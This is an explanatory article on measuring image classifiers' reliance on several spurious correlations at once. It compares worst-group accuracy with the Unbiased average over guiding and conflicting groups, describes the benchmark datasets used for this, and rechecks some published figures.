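# Evaluating image classifiers against several spurious correlations at once: group-wise accuracy and the Unbiased average

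## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on a single one measured?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as waterbird or landbird. Developers give it a training set of thousands of labelled pictures, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The developers then run it on a test set of pictures it has not seen and report the share of correct answers as its accuracy.

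Most photographs of waterbirds also show water. The background is then a bias attribute, which is a feature of the image that is irrelevant to the task but correlated with the class in the training data. The link between background and class is a spurious correlation. It holds in training but may fail in use, because a waterbird on land is still a waterbird. Kirichenko (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, defines the term similarly, as a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is irrelevant to the true labelling rule.

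A model that relies on a spurious correlation in its data has learned a shortcut, a decision rule that uses a bias attribute in place of the feature that defines the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, and gives the example of a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but no better than random guessing once location no longer matched shape, so it had been classifying by position. That rule was consistent with the training data because position and shape fitted the labels equally well.

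Researchers study this problem under several names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that the communities working on "shortcut learning", the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading unrelated signals) and "distributionally robust optimization" mostly cite their own work. Their examples of the problem include a classifier that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photo and another that recognized wolves by the snow behind them.

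### Two datasets, four groups each

Most research on single spurious correlations in images uses two datasets. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) put both into their current form in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*.

Sagawa and colleagues made the artificial Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of an existing collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The class is the type of bird, and the bias attribute is the background.

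CelebA is a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. Here the class is hair colour, blond or not blond, and the bias attribute is gender, which the dataset records as male or female. The two are correlated because few of the blond celebrities in the collection are men, not because anyone designed the dataset that way.

Each image belongs to a group defined by its class and its attribute value, so the number of groups is the number of classes times the number of attribute values. Two classes and two attribute values give four groups. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) lists the size of each group.

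| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
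| CelebA | Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

In Waterbirds, both backgrounds strongly predict the type of bird: 98% of the training birds on land are landbirds, and 85% of those on water are waterbirds. In CelebA, by contrast, gender strongly predicts hair color mainly for men. Only 2% of the men in the training set are blond, so a male face is strong evidence against blond hair, while 24% of the women are blond, so a female face is only weak evidence about hair color.

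### What average accuracy hides

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, large for a confident wrong answer and close to zero for a confident right one. ERM looks for the model with the smallest average penalty over the training images:

average loss = (loss on image 1 + loss on image 2 + … + loss on image n) / n

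Average accuracy weights every image equally, so each group counts in proportion to its size. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier that predicts from the background alone is right on about 4,555 of 4,795 images, or 95%, but wrong on every waterbird on land. In CelebA, blond men are 1,387 of the 162,770 training images, so a classifier that got all of them wrong and everyone else right would have an accuracy of 99.1%.

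An ordinary test set does not expose this. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data for testing, so, as Delzer and Bender point out, the test images contain the same spurious correlation. The CelebA test set, for example, contains 180 blond men among 19,962 faces. Sagawa and colleagues avoided this problem with Waterbirds because they controlled how the images were made. They placed half the test birds in each class on water and half on land, to have enough of the rare combinations to measure. To get an average that still reflects the training data, they weighted each group's accuracy by its share of the training set. Later papers call this figure in-distribution accuracy.

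### Worst-group accuracy

As a remedy, the field adopted worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each class-by-attribute group.

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network, with ERM under three settings: the usual one, a strong penalty on large weights, and stopping after a single pass through the data. The table gives the test accuracy for each setting, in percent.

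| ERM setting | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 97.3 | 60.0 | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| Early stop | 93.8 | 6.7 | 94.6 | 25.0 |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy varies by 3.5 points across the three settings, while worst-group accuracy varies by more than 53. On CelebA, the setting with the best average accuracy does not have the best worst-group accuracy. Training accuracy does not reveal this problem either. Under the usual setting, the network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group, including the rarest, but still misclassified many new images of the same kind.

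A debiasing method is a training method that aims to stop a model from relying on bias attributes. One example is Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko introduced in 2022. An image classifier first turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer then weighs those features to choose a class. DFR keeps the features that ERM produced and retrains only the last layer, on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold. Background features no longer help predict the class in these images, so the retrained layer gives them less weight.

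In the 2024 comparison by Chakraborty and colleagues, ERM had an average accuracy of 98.1% and a worst-group accuracy of 76.8% on Waterbirds, and 95.9% and 41.1% on CelebA. DFR raised worst-group accuracy to 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy to 96.7% and 91.1%. The drop of nearly five points in average accuracy on CelebA is typical of these methods, because a model that can no longer rely on gender is somewhat less accurate in the large groups.

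In a more direct check, removing the backgrounds from the Waterbirds test images lowered the ERM model's mean accuracy from 98.1% to 44.2%. Some of that drop may have occurred because training included no birds on blank backgrounds, but a classifier that relied only on the bird should not have lost half its accuracy.

These numbers are historical, and the ERM ones call for some caution because ERM's worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe. *Improving Robustness to Multiple Spurious Correlations by Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports 63.7% for ERM on Waterbirds, which matches a figure from the 2019 paper but is 13 points below the one in *ExMap*. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports new ERM runs at 73.2% on Waterbirds and 44.6% on CelebA. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026)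 reports only 51.0% on Waterbirds, from a deliberately simple setup that refits just the last layer. A debiasing method should therefore be compared with an ERM model trained with the same recipe. The gap itself has persisted across all these setups. Methods have also come to need less labelling. SAGE, which generates extra training images for under-represented clusters, reaches 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA without manual group labels.

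### Why the field took up the minimum

Part of the reason is a guarantee. Suppose that a classifier has accuracies a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ in the four groups, and that in use the groups turn up in proportions q₁ to q₄, which sum to one. Its accuracy in use is then

q₁a₁ + q₂a₂ + q₃a₃ + q₄a₄

A classifier's accuracy on any mixture of the groups is a weighted average of its accuracies on each group, so it cannot be lower than worst-group accuracy, and it gets that low only when every image comes from the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues make the argument in terms of loss, where the worst case over all mixtures equals the highest loss in any one group. Their method, group DRO, trains on that quantity directly. The guarantee covers changes in how often each group appears, but not changes in what the images within a group look like, such as those caused by a new camera or a new species.

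Worst-group accuracy is also hard to inflate, because it rises only when accuracy on the worst group does. Average accuracy can rise without much change in the smallest groups. On CelebA, if the groups keep their training proportions, a one-point gain on women who are not blond, the largest group, adds 0.44 points to the average. DFR raised accuracy on blond men, the smallest group, from 41.1% to 86.9%, which adds only 0.39 points.

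The group with the lowest accuracy is sometimes the one that matters most. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied the detection of pleural effusion, fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier that has learned to look for tubes and similar devices will do well on patients already under treatment and fail on those who have the fluid but no device, who may not have been diagnosed yet. Images of this second group made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training images.

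Seven years after the 2019 paper, group-robust training is still, as Octadion and colleagues put it, "evaluated almost entirely by worst-group accuracy", even though this metric is a minimum and so ignores the accuracy of all the other groups.

### The assumption of a single attribute

Someone has to choose the groups before worst-group accuracy can be measured. The choice seems easy in Waterbirds and CelebA because each benchmark has one designated bias attribute, and everything else in the image is assumed to be harmless. Kim and colleagues object that methods developed on such data assume a single type of bias, and that this assumption often fails in practice, where a classifier can learn several biases at once.

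The definition allows more than one attribute. In a side experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model with 64 groups, defined by hair colour and five other attributes: lipstick as a stand-in for gender, and four distractors such as eyeglasses and smiling. Its worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for a model trained with gender itself and 37.8% for ERM. But they still measured accuracy on the original four groups, hair colour by gender, so if the model had come to rely on eyeglasses, the score could easily have failed to show it.

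Classifiers that recognize cows on grass can fail to recognize one on a beach, which is the standard example Geirhos and colleagues use. Suppose that most of the cows in the training set also stand beside a fence. The fence is a second spurious attribute, as irrelevant to being a cow as the grass is and as useful for guessing. UrbanCars, a benchmark of cars with a background and a nearby object, has this structure. If the classifier misses a cow on a beach with no fence, a test that sorts images by background alone will attribute the error to the beach background, though the missing fence may have caused it. If there is a fence on the beach, the classifier may recognize the cow, and the same test will record a success on an unusual background.

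## How are images sorted into guiding and conflicting groups, and how is the Unbiased average computed?

Sorting the cow pictures by both background and fence removes the ambiguity. A developer can then compare accuracy across four groups: grass with a fence, grass without one, beach with a fence, and beach without one. In 2024, Kim and colleagues gave a rule for this kind of sorting that works for any number of classes and bias attributes. Their main example is MultiCelebA, a subset of the CelebA faces in which the class is high or low cheekbones and the bias attributes are gender and age.

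### The sorting rule

The rule needs only the labels of the training images.

1. For each class, count how many training images have each value of an attribute. The most common value is the guiding value for that class, and every other value is conflicting.
2. Repeat the count for each of the other attributes.
3. Give every image one letter per attribute: G if it has the guiding value for its own class, C if it does not.
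4. Put images with the same letters into the same group.

With D attributes there are 2^D combinations of letters, so two attributes give four groups. The table shows the four groups in the MultiCelebA training set, where the first letter stands for gender and the second for age.

| Group | Faces with high cheekbones | Faces with low cheekbones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GG | 44,582 young women | 16,220 old men | 60,802 |
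| GC | 2,200 old women | 800 young men | 3,000 |
| CG | 2,200 young men | 800 old women | 3,000 |
| CC | 110 old men | 40 young women | 150 |

Among the faces with high cheekbones, 46,782 are women and 2,310 are men, so female is the guiding value for that class. Among those with low cheekbones, 17,020 are men and 840 are women, so male is the guiding value. The counts for age are the same, with young as the guiding value for high cheekbones and old for low. A person's group depends on how their attributes fit the class, so a young man belongs to CG if he has high cheekbones and to GC if he has low ones.

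### Where the rule breaks down

The rule works on MultiCelebA because the two classes have opposite guiding values. Kim and colleagues assume, when they explain spurious correlations, that most images of one class have one attribute value and most images of another class have a different one. But the counting rule includes no check for this, and the standard CelebA task of classifying hair as blond or not blond does not meet the condition. Its training set has more women than men among the blond faces and slightly more women than men among the rest, so applying the rule literally makes female the guiding value for both classes.

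Suppose a classifier calls every woman blond and every man not blond. The guiding group now holds all the women, and the conflicting group holds all the men. The classifier is right only about the blond women and the men who aren't blond. If both classes count equally, it scores 50% in each group, so the breakdown shows no difference between the groups even though the classifier uses only gender.

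An older definition, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), avoids this. It calls an image "bias-aligned" if a rule based on the bias attribute alone would classify it correctly, and "bias-conflicting" if that rule would get it wrong. Under the rule "women are blond, men are not", a man with dark hair is aligned, even though most of the people with dark hair in the training set are women. The two definitions agree whenever the most common value of the bias attribute differs between classes, as in MultiCelebA and Waterbirds. Anyone who applies the counting rule to a new dataset should first check that this condition holds.

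Neither definition implies that a trained model uses the shortcut. Nam and colleagues showed this with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit usually has its own colour. They trained one network to name the digit, with colour as the bias attribute, and tested it on images in which colour and digit were unrelated. Its accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 96.4% for a network trained on data without the correlation. They trained another network to name the colour, with the digit as the bias attribute, and it scored 99.97%, compared with 100% without the correlation. The correlation was equally strong in both cases, but it greatly reduced accuracy only when the bias attribute was easier to learn than the class.

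### What pooling the classes gains and loses

Each of the four groups contains every class. This is the main difference from the groups used for worst-group accuracy, which are defined by class and attributes together. MultiCelebA has eight of those groups. For example, one is high cheekbones, female and young, and another is low cheekbones, female and young.

In a class-by-attribute group, every image has the same correct label. A classifier that labels every image "high cheekbones" therefore scores 100% in four of the eight groups and 0% in the other four, and this pattern has nothing to do with gender or age. In the pooled groups, it scores 50% in every group if the two classes count equally. Kim and colleagues stress that a model can perform the actual classification task within each of their groups. A difference between two groups then points to the attributes rather than a general preference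 for one class.

Pooling the classes also keeps the number of groups small. Multi-Color MNIST, a set of digits with one background colour on the left and another on the right, has ten classes, and pooling them reduces the number of groups from 40 to four. This makes the table easier to read, and each accuracy is computed from more test images.

A pooled score can hide a class with much lower accuracy than the others. *Removing Multiple Biases through the Lens of Multi-task Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Kim, Kang and colleagues (2023), reported the lowest class-by-attribute accuracy beside the four pooled ones. DFR, which retrains only a network's last layer, had 28.5% accuracy in CC, its lowest pooled group, but 12.3% in its lowest class-by-attribute group. For ERM, the two figures were 30.3% and 23.9%. The 2024 paper dropped this column from its MultiCelebA results, so its table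 doesn't show how uneven accuracy is across classes.

Pooling also merges attribute values. If an attribute has ten values, nine of them are conflicting for any given class, and a classifier that fails on only one of the nine will still have fairly high accuracy in the conflicting group.

### What each group tests

Kim and colleagues interpret the four scores as follows. Any model can score high on GG, because both shortcuts lead to the right answer there. A model can score high on GC only if it does not use the age shortcut, on CG only if it does not use the gender shortcut, and on CC only if it uses neither. They recommend looking at the Unbiased average first and at CC next, while checking that scores on the remaining groups are not much worse than on CC.

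To separate the two attributes, they compare pairs of groups. For gender, the comparison is between the two groups that begin with G and the two that begin with C. The ERM model in the 2024 paper scored 98.2% in GG, 89.2% in GC, 58.2% in CG and 19.0% in CC, so the calculation is

gender: (98.2 + 89.2) / 2 − (58.2 + 19.0) / 2 = 93.7 − 38.6 = 55.1 points

age: (98.2 + 58.2) / 2 − (89.2 + 19.0) / 2 = 78.2 − 54.1 = 24.1 points

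By this measure, a conflicting gender lowers the model's accuracy more than twice as much as a conflicting age does. For the paper's proposed method, both differences are under two points.

The reading of GC and CG is too strong, because a classifier can score 100% in both groups while relying on both attributes. One example is a classifier that takes a majority vote among three cues: the cheekbones, gender and age. The cheekbones and gender give the right answer in GC, and the cheekbones and age give it in CG, so the majority is right in both groups. The majority is wrong only in CC, where gender and age both give the wrong answer.

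On Multi-Color MNIST, Kim and colleagues report that ERM scores 96.5% in GC, where the left colour guides and the right colour conflicts, 79.5% in CG, where the roles are reversed, and 20.8% in CC, where both conflict. CG and CC differ only in whether the right colour guides or conflicts, so the drop between them shows that the model relies heavily on the right colour when the left one conflicts, even though the high GC score could suggest that it ignores the right colour. A high score in GC or CG therefore shows only that the conflicting colour does not decide the answer when the other cues point against it. Only a high score in CC is evidence against reliance on both colours, and even then the model may still give them some weight.

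### The two averages

Write A for the accuracy in a group. With two attributes, the Unbiased average is

Unbiased average = (A_GG + A_GC + A_CG + A_CC) / 4

and with D attributes it is the sum of all the group accuracies divided by 2^D. In-distribution accuracy uses the same accuracies but multiplies each by p, the group's share of the training set:

in-distribution accuracy = p_GG × A_GG + p_GC × A_GC + p_CG × A_CG + p_CC × A_CC

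On MultiCelebA there is one more step. An appendix to the 2024 paper explains that each group accuracy is itself a mean of two class accuracies. For GG, for instance,

A_GG = (accuracy on young women with high cheekbones + accuracy on old men with low cheekbones) / 2

Without this step the larger class could dominate. In the training set, 73% of the faces in every group have high cheekbones.

The shares follow from a single number. Kim and colleagues chose the training images so that 95.3% have the guiding gender and 95.3% have the guiding age. An image with a conflicting gender is no more likely than any other to have a conflicting age, so the shares multiply:

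- GG: 0.953 × 0.953 = 90.82%
- GC: 0.953 × 0.047 = 4.48%
- CG: 0.047 × 0.953 = 4.48%
- CC: 0.047 × 0.047 = 0.22%

CC thus has a weight of 25% in the Unbiased average and 0.22% in in-distribution accuracy, so a model that went from getting every CC image wrong to getting every one right would gain 25 points on the first measure and 0.22 on the second. ERM's in-distribution accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 points over three training runs, so the 0.22-point gain would be hard to distinguish from variation between runs.

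The next table applies both formulas to four imaginary classifiers that read their cues perfectly. All numbers are percentages.

| What the classifier uses | GG | GC | CG | CC | Unbiased average | In-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheekbones only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gender only | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 95.3 |
| Age only | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 95.3 |
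| Majority vote of all three | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 | 99.8 |

In-distribution accuracy barely separates the majority vote from the ideal classifier. The Unbiased average separates them much better. It also gives any rule that ignores the cheekbones a score of exactly 50%, the same as guessing. For each combination of gender and age, such a rule gives the same answer for faces with high and low cheekbones, so it is right about one class and wrong about the other. The eight class-by-attribute accuracies therefore average 50%.

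But the average is the same for the classifier that uses only gender and the one that uses only age. It measures how much accuracy depends on the shortcuts in total, so you need the four separate scores to identify which shortcut is responsible.

### Checking the published averages

Anyone can recompute the Unbiased average from a published breakdown. For the method proposed in the 2024 paper, the four scores on MultiCelebA are 82.4, 85.1, 81.7 and 82.6. Their mean is 82.95, which matches the printed 82.9 to within rounding. Nine of the eleven rows in that table match in this way. The exceptions are ERM and JTT. JTT trains a second model with extra weight on groups found with the help of an ERM model.

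| Row | GG | GC | CG | CC | Mean of the four | Printed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 82.4 | 85.1 | 81.7 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| ERM | 98.2 | 89.2 | 58.2 | 19.0 | 66.2 | 63.8 |
| JTT | 76.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 51.9 | 63.5 | 64.7 |

The paper uses the class accuracies to compute the four group scores, and the appendix defines the Unbiased average as the mean of those four scores. The way the paper pools the classes therefore does not explain the difference.

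The 2023 workshop version has a different ERM row, with group scores of 91.0, 84.4, 50.1 and 30.3 and a correct average of 63.9. Its averages for JTT and for upweighting, which gives a larger loss to images from small groups, are each off by 1.8 points. The 2024 paper prints the same group scores for upweighting with the correct average. It also gives ERM an average of 63.8, with a standard deviation of 1.2, for both two and three attributes (the third is whether the mouth is slightly open). For the other methods in both tables, the average falls when the third attribute is added.

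The errors change some comparisons but do not overturn the paper's findings. With an ERM average of 66.2, the proposed method's lead over ERM shrinks from 19.1 points to 16.8. JTT, slightly above ERM in the printed averages, drops below it.

In-distribution accuracy is harder to check. Weighting the four ERM scores by the shares above gives 95.8%, but the table lists 97.0%. The same calculation for the proposed method gives 82.5%, compared with the published 84.3%. The paper defines in-distribution accuracy as a mean weighted by the size of each group in training, where "group" could mean either the four pooled groups or the eight finer ones. The two versions can differ because the pooled scores count both classes equally, while most of the training images have high cheekbones.

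### Where the terms come from

Researchers called test sets "unbiased" before they began averaging accuracy over groups. *Learning Not to Learn* (2018) gave each digit its own colour in training and a randomly chosen colour in testing, and called the test sets unbiased.

The term "unbiased accuracy", meaning a mean of group scores, seems to originate with Bahng, Chun and colleagues in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations* (October 2019). They wanted to know whether classifiers of everyday photographs rely on texture. Since the textures were unlabelled, they clustered the images by texture, computed the accuracy for each combination of texture and class, and took the unweighted mean over all combinations that contained at least one image. ResNet50, a standard network that Sagawa and colleagues also used, scored 91.7% on ordinary test images and 78.3% by this measure.

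An early test in the same paper used two bias attributes, background colour and background texture. Each digit had a usual colour and a usual texture, and one or both were random at test time. A small network scored 100% with both correlations in place, 45.1% with random colours, 85.8% with random textures and 29.6% with both random. These figures show that colour mattered more than texture, but they don't separate guiding from conflicting images, because one random colour in ten is the guiding colour by chance.

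Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022) introduced the four-way breakdown with Multi-Color MNIST in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*. They took the terms "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" from Nam and colleagues and applied them to the left and right colours separately. They reported accuracy for all four combinations and called the mean "unbiased accuracy". Their ordinary network scored 100.0%, 97.1%, 27.5% and 5.2%, for an average of 57.4%. Kim and colleagues adopted this layout, changed "aligned" to "guiding" and shortened the group names to two letters. *BiaSwap* (2021), a method that generates extra training images, had already paired "bias-guiding" with "bias-contrary".

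Later papers still use different terms. *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* (2023) uses "bias-misaligned" for conflicting images, while *BiasEdit* (2026) uses "bias-conflict". *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) calls the summary score "Average Accuracy", meaning accuracy on a test set that usually has as many aligned images as conflicting ones. In work on worst-group accuracy, by contrast, "average accuracy" normally reflects the group proportions in the training data.

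| Work | Guiding | Conflicting | Summary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nam and colleagues | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Accuracy on the unbiased evaluation set |
| *BiaSwap* | Bias-guiding | Bias-contrary | Unbiased |
| Li and colleagues | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Unbiased accuracy |
| *Mining bias-target Alignment from Voronoi Cells* | Bias-aligned | Bias-misaligned | Accuracy on an unbiased dataset |
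| *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* | Bias-aligned | Bias-conflicting | Average Accuracy |
| Kim and colleagues | Bias-guiding | Bias-conflicting | UNBIASED |

### One name, several formulas

The differences go beyond wording. Nam and colleagues' test set has the same number of images for every pair of class and attribute value. With ten digits and ten colours there are 100 such pairs, and the colour is guiding in only ten of them, so guiding images make up 10% of the test set rather than 50%.

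For the network that scored 50.3% on this set, accuracy was about 100% on guiding images and 44.8% on conflicting ones:

0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 44.8 = 50.3

If guiding and conflicting images had equal weight, as in the average that Li and colleagues introduced, the same network would score

(100 + 44.8) / 2 = 72.4

A classifier that used only colour would get 10% by one formula and 50% by the other. The formulas give the same result when there are two classes and two attribute values, so the problem does not arise on MultiCelebA. On datasets with more classes, "unbiased" scores from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same weights.

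Researchers also use other formulas to choose between models during development. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (2022) proposes the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of the accuracies on aligned and conflicting images, or 2ac / (a + c) for accuracies a and c. The digit network scores 61.9%, because a harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two accuracies. The score is zero if either accuracy is zero. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) keeps equal weights but doesn't need attribute labels. The method deliberately trains a biased classifier and uses its predictions in place of the attribute. With K classes, there are K² combinations of true class and biased prediction, and each counts for 1/K² of the score.

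Sometimes a column's label does not make clear which images it covers. *BiaSwap* lists 58.87% under "Unbiased" for its full method on bFFHQ, a set of faces in which the class is age and the bias attribute is gender. Li and colleagues reprint that figure as accuracy on conflicting images alone. The *BiaSwap* table also lists 99.13% for guiding images, so if 58.87% were the equal-weight mean of the two groups, accuracy on conflicting images would be only 18.6%.

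## Which datasets allow such a test, and how were they built?

To fill in all four groups, a developer needs images labelled with the class and both bias attributes. The test images must cover every combination, including those that almost never occur in training. Ordinary photo collections rarely offer this, so researchers have built most of the datasets themselves. *VB-Mitigator* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025) collects seven common benchmarks in one software package, but only two have more than one labelled bias attribute.

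The table describes the five main datasets. "All conflicting" is the group in which every attribute conflicts (CC when there are two attributes).

| Dataset | Classes | Bias attributes (guiding share in training) | "All conflicting" share of training set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Color MNIST | Ten digits | Left colour (99%), right colour (95%) | 0.05% | Balanced |
| UrbanCars | Urban or country car | Background (95%), object (95%) | 0.25%, or 20 images | Balanced |
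| MultiCelebA | High or low cheekbones | Gender (95.3%), age (95.3%) | 0.22%, or 150 images | Unequal class sizes, evened out by averaging |
| Waterbirds-2S | Waterbird or landbird | Background (95%), watermark (90%) | 0.5% | Every bird in all four versions |
| Four-shortcut CIFAR-10 | Cat or dog | Patch, tint, border, grating (95% each) | 0.0006% | Every image in all 16 versions |

The shares for Multi-Color MNIST, Waterbirds-2S and the CIFAR-10 set are calculated by multiplication, assuming the attributes are independent within each class.

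### Digits on two colours

Li and colleagues made Multi-Color MNIST in 2022 by modifying Nam and colleagues' program for generating Colored MNIST so that it colours the left and right sides of the background separately. They made the left colour the stronger cue because they expected unequal correlations to be more common in practice. In further experiments, they varied the left colour's guiding share between 95% and 99.5% while keeping the right colour's at 95%.

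Each colour is guiding in half of the test images. If Multi-Color MNIST uses all 60,000 MNIST training images, the CC group has about 30 of them, or three per digit.

Following a common practice in earlier work, Kim and colleagues chose their training settings by the Unbiased average on this dataset's test set, which makes scores look better than they should. For UrbanCars and MultiCelebA, they used separate validation images.

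The dataset is still in use, for example in *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026). A similar dataset, FB-Biased-MNIST, gives each digit a usual background colour and a usual colour for the digit itself. These usual colours appear 90%, 95% or 99% of the time, depending on the version. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) uses the same design under the name FB-CMNIST. Because the digit's colour covers the same pixels as the digit, a model cannot avoid this bias by ignoring part of the image.

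### Cars pasted into scenes

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, which applies the same idea to photographs. Each image shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and a smaller object to its right. The researchers built the images in five steps.

1. Sort the 196 car models in Stanford Cars, an existing photo collection, into urban cars (such as sedans and hatchbacks) and country cars (such as pickups and vans).
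2. Cut out each car with a program that marks which pixels belong to which object, and discard any cut-out that includes a person.
3. Take backgrounds from Places, a collection of scenes. Alleys, crosswalks and gas stations are among the urban scenes, while the country scenes are forest, field and desert roads. Discard scenes that already contain people, cars or any of the objects used in the next step.
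4. Cut out the extra objects from LVIS, a collection of photographs with outlined objects. The urban ones are fire hydrants, stop signs, street signs, parking meters and traffic lights, and the country ones are cows, horses and sheep.
5. Scale the car to half the width of the image and the object to a quarter, and paste both onto the background.

The background and the object are independent within each class, and each class has 4,000 training images. Of these 8,000 images, 380 have only a conflicting background, 380 have only a conflicting object, and 20 have both, with 10 in each class.

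The size of the UrbanCars test set is less clear. The paper's appendix gives 500 images each for validation and testing, but 500 does not divide evenly into eight class-by-attribute groups. Published scores suggest that 500 is the number per class. Sarridis and colleagues report worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars for twelve methods, averaged over five runs, and eleven of the twelve are multiples of 0.16 percentage points. That is the smallest possible step for five runs on a group of 125 images (100 / 625 = 0.16), and eight groups of that size make 1,000 images, or 500 per class.

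The class labels contain at least one oddity. The 2012 Aston Martin V8 Vantage convertible is listed as a country car, although its coupé version is listed as an urban car.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues could not publish the finished images because the providers of Places do not own the copyright to its photographs, so they released the code that assembles the images. The dataset also includes outlines of the car and the object, which let users replace the background later. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025) uses the separate parts to isolate one correlation at a time. It divides UrbanCars into three datasets, including one in which only the background is spurious and one in which only the object is.

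### Real faces in chosen proportions

Kim and colleagues objected that the earlier datasets with several biases consisted of synthetic images, so they built MultiCelebA from real photographs. They still set the strength of the correlations themselves, by keeping only 41% of the faces in the CelebA training set (66,952 of 162,770) to reach the shares of guiding samples they wanted.

To confirm that a model would pick up these correlations, Kim and colleagues ran a check adapted from Scimeca and colleagues (2022). They trained a ResNet18 network only on GG images, which show young women with high cheekbones and old men with low ones. Cheekbones, gender and age always coincide in these images, so a network can classify every image correctly by using any one of the three. They then tested the network on images in which the three labels no longer coincided, and compared its answers with each label.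 The answers matched gender and age, the two bias attributes, better than they matched cheekbones.

The researchers picked gender and age from CelebA's 40 attributes, then picked cheekbones as the class, and then ran this check, which confirmed their choice.

When adding attributes, the researchers required that every bias attribute correlate with the class and that no two always occur together, since the second would then add nothing. They chose a slightly open mouth as the third attribute and smiling as the fourth. For these extended versions, they used the models trained on the two-attribute version without further training and sorted the test images into eight or 16 groups. With three attributes, only 0.07% of the training images, or about 47 faces, conflict with the correlations for all three.

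The two added attributes may be relevant to the task. A smile lifts the cheeks, so it may change the feature that the class label describes. A model that gives some weight to smiling could be using reasonable evidence about cheekbones. Gender and age are easier to defend as bias attributes.

Four attributes is close to the limit for this approach. Kim and colleagues had difficulty finding more than five that met both conditions, even in CelebA. Adding attributes also leaves some groups with no test images, so their accuracy can't be measured.

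### ImageNet: altered copies in place of groups

ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has no labels for background, texture or watermarks, so researchers cannot sort its images into guiding and conflicting groups. Instead, they change one feature in all the test images and measure how much accuracy falls.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues did this for a shortcut they discovered in the "carton" class. Many of its training photographs have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle, giving the name of a carton factory or a contact person. None of the carton photographs in the validation set, which serves as the test set, has such a watermark. ResNet50 classifies only 48% of them correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images.

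To create ImageNet-W, the researchers printed a semi-transparent watermark across the middle of every validation image, repeating the Chinese word for "shortcut" three times. With the watermark, ResNet50's accuracy over all classes fell by 26.7 points, and its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

The rise is the clearer evidence of a shortcut, because if the watermark had only hidden part of the carton, it should have made the carton harder to recognize. The overall fall is harder to interpret. The average probability ResNet50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points, so much of the lost accuracy probably came from images misclassified as something other than a carton. Some of the loss may also be due to the watermark covering the object.

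The size of the fall also depends on the watermark's text, and ranged from 2.7 to 12.3 points with six other texts in five languages. The researchers chose their text because it produced larger changes and looked more like the watermarks in the training photographs. A gap on ImageNet-W therefore measures the effect of one especially effective watermark.

For texture and background, they used test sets that already existed.

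| Cue | Altered images | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | ImageNet-W: a watermark on every image | The original images, 1,000 classes |
| Texture | Stylized ImageNet: the same objects with textures taken from other pictures | The original images, 1,000 classes |
| Texture | ImageNet-R: drawings, sculptures and other depictions | Ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes |
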